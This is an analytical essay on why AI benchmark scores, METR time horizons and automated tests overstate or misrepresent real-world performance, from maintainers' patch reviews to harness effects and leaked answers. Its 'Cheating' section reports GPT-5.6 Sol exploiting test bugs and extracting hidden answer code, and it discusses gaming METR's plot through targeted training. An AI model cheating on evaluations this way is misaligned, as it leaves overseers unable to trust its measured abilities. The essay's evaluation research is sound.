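In a small comparison of this kind in August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real jobs from large open-source projects, and scored the attempts with both automated tests and a full review by its own staff. The model passed the tests on 38% of the jobs, but the reviewers would not have accepted any of its solutions into the project's main code as they stood. Much of what was missing was finishing work, such as documentation, extra tests and tidy formatting. METR estimated that a solution that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of human work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole job. The 38% pass rate therefore overstated how much of the work was finished, though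 a score of zero would have hidden a lot of useful work.

In the larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models. METR asked them to accept each patch or request changes, as they would in their normal work, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it.

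Maintainers disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points. It also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

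Objections to style explain only part of the gap. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. The gap hardly changed when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The review differed from normal code review in several ways. The maintainers had no automated checks and may have recognised old human patches, which would make the agents look worse, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The biggest difference is that each model got one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a patch after the first review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suspects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. A fairer comparison would measure how long people and agents take to reach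 a finished patch, including revisions.

### Whether developers get faster

A company that buys a coding agent mostly wants its developers to finish more work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test directly whether AI tools help developers do this. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

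Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

The developers' own judgment, both before and after the work, had wrongly suggested a speedup, and so had benchmark scores. METR notes that the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which was part of why the slowdown surprised the researchers. They think the maintainers' rejections make the slowdown slightly less surprising, since someone has to repair or discard code that passes its tests but isn't good enough to merge.

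The 19% is not a reliable estimate for programmers in general. These developers had years of experience with their own code, so an assistant was less useful to them than it would have been to a newcomer. The models they used are also long out of date.

In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment, mostly with new developers, and it published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially, and that the true gain was probably larger than the raw estimates.

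Selection made the trial understate how much time AI saves. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the jobs on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. The average saving is 25%. If she keeps three of the five jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining seven is only 14%. Randomisation can't correct this, because she chooses which jobs to submit before they are randomly assigned. The bias probably grows as the tools improve, since developers lose more by working without them.

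Many developers had also started running several agents at once. If a developer supervises three jobs in parallel for an hour, each job takes an hour by the clock but only about 20 minutes of her attention. METR now considers the study design unreliable and is changing it. The 2025 slowdown and the later speed-up can't be compared cleanly, because the second sample left out some of the people and jobs that would have shown the largest gains.

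Companies often track activity instead, because it is easy to count. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. A manager who estimated the benefit from lines of code or similar counts could overstate it sixfold. Even releases are a proxy, because people may not want what developers release. But the 180% is the top of a range, and some of the extra code may reach users later or in bigger releases, so these results don't prove that most of the extra activity was wasted.

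### Virology questions and laboratory work

The gap between test and outcome looks even wider in biology, though the two studies measured quite different things. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions matched to their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

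*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with actual laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models plus the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable benefit or harm on its main measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated from the combined results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

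The trial shows that a model's expert-level test score doesn't mean its users will get expert-level results, though it doesn't show that the models were useless to novices. The virology test measures how a model answers when an expert has already framed the problem well. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model, and carry out the advice by hand. The models in the trial were from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more or less.

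### Agents doing AI companies' own research

In its September 2026 report, OpenAI published success rates for coding agents on work that its researchers wanted done. An AI classifier examined the researchers' sessions with the agents, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length.

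These results are much closer to the target than a benchmark is, but they depend on several judgment calls. The human times are the classifier's estimates, not measurements. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A task could also count as a success when the agent needed help. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to intervene at least once.

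The November update covers tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), the rates from August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

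Some of these differences may arise because monitoring jobs are shorter than coding jobs. But if success varies this widely across kinds of work, a research manager can't learn much from a single time horizon about which jobs to hand over.

OpenAI has warned that part of the improvement could come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. The September data show such changes. Agents spent most of their effort on research and infrastructure code in January, and technical help and monitoring had grown notably by August.

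Such a change can raise the average even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If it grows to half and the agents get no better at either job, the rate rises to 52%. The average can also fall without the agents getting worse, when researchers come to trust them and give them harder work.

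An AI agent may execute a task well and still contribute little to research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

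Two case studies are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have already answered a question themselves may judge someone else's answer strictly. Still, this is one of the few checks of a research project's final output. These agents would have scored high on a benchmark that measured only engineering. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers described a similar weakness, saying that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close review.

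### Naam's gap of 33 to 41 times

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, it published a chart much like OpenAI's but covering only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both companies' data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding task lengths based on benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

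Naam estimates those longer horizons using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements of the models in question. His ratios imply benchmark-based horizons of about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI. The longest 80% horizon he shows on METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

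Using those 4 hours instead of the extrapolated values gives ratios of about 27 for Google and 15 for OpenAI. The rule of thumb might therefore account for a factor of about two, and part of that is probably real progress since Mythos. It doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

One reply is that insiders work faster than the people Kwa and colleagues timed, who had no background in the particular task. In METR's small comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing Naam's ratios by that range leaves a gap of roughly 2 to 7 times at OpenAI and 2 to 8 times at Google.

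Naam anticipates this reply. He accepts that experts in a particular area can be up to ten times faster, but points out that his gaps are larger than that. The reply also works only if the companies' figures describe insiders, a weakness he could have pressed further. OpenAI's September report describes its times only as estimates for "a human", and if the classifier was estimating how long a capable outsider would need, there is nothing to correct.

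METR and OpenAI also define success differently, since METR scores its tasks automatically. In the study of maintainers, METR calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval, which METR describes as roughly a sevenfold overstatement. Multiplying the factor of five for insiders by the factor of seven for stricter judging gives 35, which is within Naam's range of 33 to 41.

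That match is only suggestive. The sevenfold figure is for one model at 50% success, whereas Naam compares horizons at 80%. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's classifier is as strict as a maintainer. The two factors may also overlap.

The selection of tasks could push the ratio in either direction. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can score, which tend to be cleaner than real work, where researchers may give agents vague or impossible jobs or the agents' tools may fail. If 15% of jobs are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon will be much shorter than its skill alone implies. Naam allowed for this in OpenAI's case, so his figure of 16 minutes is higher than the one OpenAI's own data give. He says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

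Together, the replies explain much of the gap, but for many purposes they don't make it smaller. An OpenAI manager who uses METR's chart to plan her colleagues' work will be badly wrong, even if METR measured exactly what it set out to measure. Naam's claim that the charts themselves are wrong is weaker, because METR never defined its hours as the time insiders would take.

### Using proxies to rank models

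Most of these studies provide little evidence about ranking because they did not compare several models on both the proxy and the outcome. The maintainer study is the main exception. The table shows how many patches from each model passed the tests, out of about 95, and the 50% horizons that METR calculated from each kind of judgment.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
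|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first in every column, so a buyer who picked the top scorer would have chosen well. But GPT-5 drops from second place on the tests to joint last when maintainers judge the patches. The rank correlation between the last two columns is only about 0.46, an extremely uncertain estimate with five models. METR also warns that these horizons are unstable because the problems don't vary much in length. However, METR's breakdown of why maintainers rejected patches independently supports the drop for GPT-5, which lost far more patches to poor code quality than the Anthropic models of similar strength.

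Automated scores therefore look usable for telling a clearly stronger model from a clearly weaker one by the same developer. In the only case anyone checked, they were a poor guide for comparing close competitors from different developers.

### Using proxies to estimate levels

The evidence on level is much stronger. Nearly all of it shows that people who took the proxy at face value would have expected too much, whether the outcome was merged code, time saved, released software or laboratory work. The studies aren't a random sample, since a surprising gap is more interesting to investigate and publish than a close match. But the gap in the maintainer study was nine times its standard error and appeared in all three projects.

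Evaluators can't fix this with a standard discount, such as dividing every horizon by seven, because the ratio of the two horizons varies too much between models. In the table above, it is 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. A discount based on Anthropic's models would have been far too small for OpenAI's.

A more promising approach is for a company to measure the discount on its own code. Its staff could review a few dozen agent patches, compare their decisions with the test results, and repeat this whenever the company switches models. This costs much more than reading a leaderboard, but much less than discovering the gap in production.

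### Using proxies to follow trends

A constant gap between proxy and outcome would be manageable for forecasters. Naam points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five, so if horizons keep doubling every four months, agents would reach any given level about 20 months later than the benchmarks suggest. Whether the gap is growing matters far more, and Naam says it is.

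METR's study offers only weak support for that. The maintainers' adjusted scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automated ones. METR says it can't draw confident conclusions about the trend, which seems right given these numbers.

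OpenAI's data allow a rough check, which treats every task of two to four hours as taking 2.8 hours and every task of four to eight hours as taking 5.7. These are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. METR's logistic curve has two parameters, so each month's two success rates are just enough to determine it.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
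| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The agents improved at a pace close to the benchmark trend when measured at 50% success, but barely improved at 80%. Naam bases his claim of slow growth from June to October on the 80% horizon, which may explain much of the contrast he sees with METR's chart.

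The fitted 80% horizon is very sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because it is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would have risen only from 2.2 to 2.4 hours. The 80% horizon would have more than doubled, from 16 minutes to 36, even though the agents had done worse. OpenAI's charts cover more task lengths than these two, so Naam's estimates are probably more reliable than this one. But a trend that looks slow at one success rate and fast at another isn't good evidence that real progress has fallen behind the benchmarks.

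The changing mix of delegated tasks also affects the 50% figure, and its five-month doubling time could be too fast or too slow. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by setting aside a fixed sample of real tasks from March and giving it to each new generation of agents. Researchers would have to judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

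## How a proxy's meaning changes while the test stays the same

Using the same tasks each year makes results easier to compare, but the relation between those results and the long-horizon property can still change. Suppose a company gives every new coding agent the same test to predict what percentage of long projects it will finish. In the first year that percentage is 0.5 times the test score, so an agent that scores 40 finishes 20% of its projects. A year later the best agent scores 60, and the company expects it to finish 30%. But the percentage is now 0.3 times the score, so the agent finishes only 18%.

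The higher score would have added 10 percentage points (0.5 × 20), but the lower multiplier took away 12 (0.2 × 60), for a net fall of 2 points, or a tenth of the original rate. The company could not have detected this fall from any number of test scores. It had to count finished projects in both years. Economists would call the change in the multiplier a failure of comparability, the condition that let Athey and colleagues apply old records to a new experiment. The multiplier can also rise, in which case test scores alone understate progress.

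### Saturation

Once models score near the maximum on a test (saturation), further progress usually looks slower than it is. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Lee reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answers can't score much above 93%. Later models could therefore gain at most about seven points over GPT-4, however much better they were.

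METR's time horizon has no maximum, so it becomes erratic instead of levelling off as models near the top of the task suite. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite take people 16 hours or longer, so a couple of lucky or unlucky results can shift the trend in either direction. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which he put at about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. Small differences in scores had large effects even before Opus 4.6. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and OpenAI's o3 about 66%, yet Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3.

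Evaluators can detect saturation when the gaps between models become smaller than the margins of error, or when those margins grow very large. METR (2026) described its enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" in a February progress report, and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It has since added longer tasks. Marcus points to the easier remedy of requiring a higher success rate, since models that pass most tasks half the time can still improve a lot at 80%. That works for a while, but the estimates then depend more on flawed tasks and odd failures.

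New tests can saturate immediately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, models solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The success rate distinguishes the Astra models from Sol but not from each other. Their costs still differ, with a median of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

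A setup error also gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI intended, so the test may have been easier than its designers thought. AISI plans to fix this and to test starting positions inside and outside the network.

### Training toward the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training on similar tasks, without seeing the test. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this is easy with METR's suite, because METR publishes a description of each HCAST task. Many of the one-to-four-hour tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs, and a company could buy or generate thousands more like them. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to improve their results on METR's chart, but companies have commercial reasons to train on the same subjects anyway.

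Training choices may already have affected the chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of METR's tasks between one and two hours long, but none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic was avoiding cybersecurity training for safety reasons. If so, that choice lowered the model's measured horizon, and a competing model with the same general ability but more cybersecurity training would have looked considerably stronger.

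The best evidence about the wider trend comes from *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI examined four measures: its own Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon (on a logarithmic scale), and two indices it built, one from several maths benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity, to the results of models released up to a given date. They then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models, mainly those released in the next six months, and repeated this with more and more data.

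Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. On these, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. After an initial jump, the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best.

The three accelerating measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on. Epoch AI suggests this could explain why it found no acceleration on WeirdML V2. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

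Training models on thousands of checkable programming tasks makes a benchmark's trend overstate progress in AI's general ability. The trend should overstate progress in programming by less, because much of what models learn from those tasks is programming. Researchers can check this by comparing progress on the benchmark with progress on work that developers haven't trained models for or can't easily score.

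Evaluators have started to collect such work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top its Capabilities Index. Repeating these tests on the next few generations of models would show whether the gap between checkable tasks and other work is growing, which a single round of results can't show.

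### Leaked answers and faulty graders

A model may also have seen the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems it had filtered for quality, and published an audit explaining why.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) began with 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 49 of these, passing the tests depended on particular implementation details. One problem required a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

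OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of all 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little legitimate progress left to measure.

OpenAI then checked whether models had seen the problems or their answers in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, across 15 turns per problem, to try to get them to recall details they could only know from training. In some cases, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, a second AI judge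 checked the strongest cases for this.

These checks show that leakage happened, but not how many points it added to scores. One hint is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. That is 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score. But OpenAI doesn't show that the model remembered all 31 answers, and earlier models may have solved some of these problems too.

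Leaked answers push a trend upwards, especially since later models have had more chances to be exposed to them. Overly strict tests lower scores and make progress seem to stall near the top, while overly lax ones accept bad solutions. These two faults can partly cancel out in a single score, which makes them hard to spot without reading the problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after the same thing happened. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated audit with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers flagged 34.1%.

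Faulty tasks can explain only part of the rise on SWE-Bench Pro. Going from failing every broken task to passing every one would account for at most 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 must have come from tasks that the engineers did not judge broken. Leaked answers could have contributed to those points too, but OpenAI found them much rarer than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI now favours tests written privately by experts and graded by trained reviewers, which are expensive but harder to leak.

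### Cheating

A model can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

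METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the runs with cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This interval was so wide because the exclusion left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

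The results differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. A model that honestly solves three of ten long tasks, fails three, and cheats on four would score 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those runs. None of these scores has to match the model's honest ability, which could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved or only on tasks that were beyond it.

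GPT-5.6 Sol's score is at least 24 times higher under the most lenient scoring rule than under the strictest. That is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the model looks about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Progress therefore seems to pause under that rule, but to speed up sharply under the lenient one. The effect was apparently much smaller a few months earlier. An AI-generated article, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives 5.7 and 13 hours for GPT-5.4, a factor of 2.3. If those figures are right, scores may not be comparable over time even when the scoring rule stays the same, because newer models cheat more.

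METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs for its reviewers. Cheating that METR misses counts as success and inflates the trend, though counting detected cheating as failure may understate the trend. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed trait of the model.

METR published all three numbers and said that none was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

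### Changing the harness

On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. In this benchmark, agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the games were the same for both scores.

The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same simple interface, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations to save space. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before acting.

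| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Whether a benchmark appears saturated can depend on the harness. This one is saturated with the Provider Adapter, and reasoning effort hardly affects scores, but with the Standard harness scores can still improve considerably and effort has a large effect.

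OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the basic point.

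A trend becomes too steep if an evaluator switches to a better harness partway through and credits the whole gain to the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the like-for-like gain was still very large, but it was 55 points rather than 92.

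Keeping the harness fixed can cause the opposite error. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning may hold back newer models more than older ones. ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should cope with the simple interface, and that sharing one interface makes comparisons fair. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers get. The two organizations want to measure different things. A company choosing an agent should look at results from the harness it will use. A researcher who wants to separate progress in models from progress in software needs to test old and new models in both kinds of harness, with earlier reasoning kept and with it discarded.

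ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. The labels also help address Marcus's argument that much of the recent progress in AI came from tools and harnesses, not from larger models. He may be right, but anyone who uses the tools still benefits from that progress.

### How much drift would undo the trend?

The strongest defence of METR's trend is that growth remains exponential under most changes to the analysis. In a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity tried another curve and still found exponential growth. Another commenter, instead of fitting a single curve, estimated success separately around each task length. This widened the intervals but gave a similar trend, and the post's author came to think the choice of curve didn't matter much. Epoch AI's finding of acceleration also held across four ways of selecting the models. When METR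 added longer tasks in November, some capabilities still appeared to be growing exponentially.

All of these checks concern only the proxy. If developers train toward easily checked tasks, every curve fitted to those tasks will show the same inflated growth, so agreement among the curves is weak evidence that the multiplier between proxy and target has stayed the same.

But the multiplier would have to change a lot to cancel the long-run growth. In the example at the start, the score rose by only half, so a 40% fall in the multiplier was enough to reverse it. METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a factor of 180. Naam estimates that the current gap between benchmarks and real work is up to 41 times. Even if that whole gap had opened since 2023, horizons on real work would still have grown more than fourfold. This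 calculation is rough, because Naam's gap is for 80% success and METR's estimates here are for 50%, but the margin is wide.

The recent acceleration, from a doubling time of about seven months to about four, is much easier to explain away. If the multiplier has been shrinking by a factor of about 2.4 a year, real progress never sped up. The figures from OpenAI's internal work can't settle whether the multiplier has been shrinking that fast. They imply a doubling time of five months at 50% success, which would mean the multiplier is shrinking by a factor of only 1.5 a year, but 19 months at 80% success, which would mean a factor of about 5.

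## Linking results when the test changes

In 1986, reading scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of American schoolchildren, were sharply lower than in 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds. The fall was implausible because reading ability across a whole country doesn't normally change that much in two years, and 13-year-olds showed no comparable decline.

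Many of the reading questions were the same in 1984 and 1986, but the booklets around them had changed. Pupils answered them alongside writing exercises in 1984, and alongside maths and science questions in 1986, in a different order and with different timings. NAEP's researchers then ran a bridge study, in which comparable random groups of pupils took the old and new versions at the same time. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Beaton and Zwick, 1990) traced much of the apparent fall in scores to these changes in format.

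A bridge study can correct a trend, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 17-year-olds averaged 290 with the old booklet in 1984 and 279 with the new one in 1986. In the bridge study, pupils average 291 with the old booklet and 282 with the new one, so the new booklet lowers scores by 9 points. Adding 9 points to the 1986 result puts it at 288 on the old scale. The fall since 1984 is then 2 points instead of 11. This correction assumes that the new booklet lowered scores by as much in 1986 as it did in the bridge study.

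AI evaluators change their tests far more often than NAEP did, because models saturate them. But they can run the old and new tests on the same model on the same day, and the first test won't affect its answers on the second. They can also retest an older model unchanged, whereas the 17-year-olds of 1984 could not be retested at the same age once they had grown older. Both are possible only while the model's developer still offers it.

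### Shared tasks and shared models

Linking two tests requires tasks or models common to both. An evaluator can keep some old tasks in the new test, use them to measure how much stronger the new models are, and then work out how hard the new tasks are. Or she can run the same models on both tests and compare their scores.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, used shared models to join about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it uses a formula from item response theory:

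score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

Here is an invented case with two benchmarks and three models.

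| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

If we set the difficulty of X at 0 and both slopes at 1, model A has a capability of 0 and model B has a capability of 2, since σ(2) is 88%. B scored 27% on Y, which puts it one unit below Y's difficulty, so Y has a difficulty of 3. C scored 73% on Y, which puts it one unit above Y's difficulty, at 4. C is therefore four units above A, although the two models never took the same test. With real data, a computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match all the scores as closely as possible.

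A and C can be compared only through B. Suppose someone reruns B on Y with a better harness, and B scores 50% instead of 27%. The estimated difficulty of Y drops to 2, and C's estimated capability drops from 4 to 3, although nobody has retested C. Any new result can change earlier estimates in this way.

Comparing scores from two editions of an index is therefore risky even when the name and the scale look the same. Suppose a new model, D, scores 82% on Y, which puts it at 3.5 in the revised edition. A journalist who compares that with C's old score of 4 will report that D is weaker, although D beat C by nine percentage points on Y.

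### What the index assumes

The formula gives each model a single capability score. Ho and colleagues accept that this is too simple, though it produces a plausible ranking. It can distort trends, however, because the mix of benchmarks changes. If most new benchmarks test programming, the index gradually shifts towards measuring programming, and the release of a model that is unusually good at programming will look like a jump in general capability.

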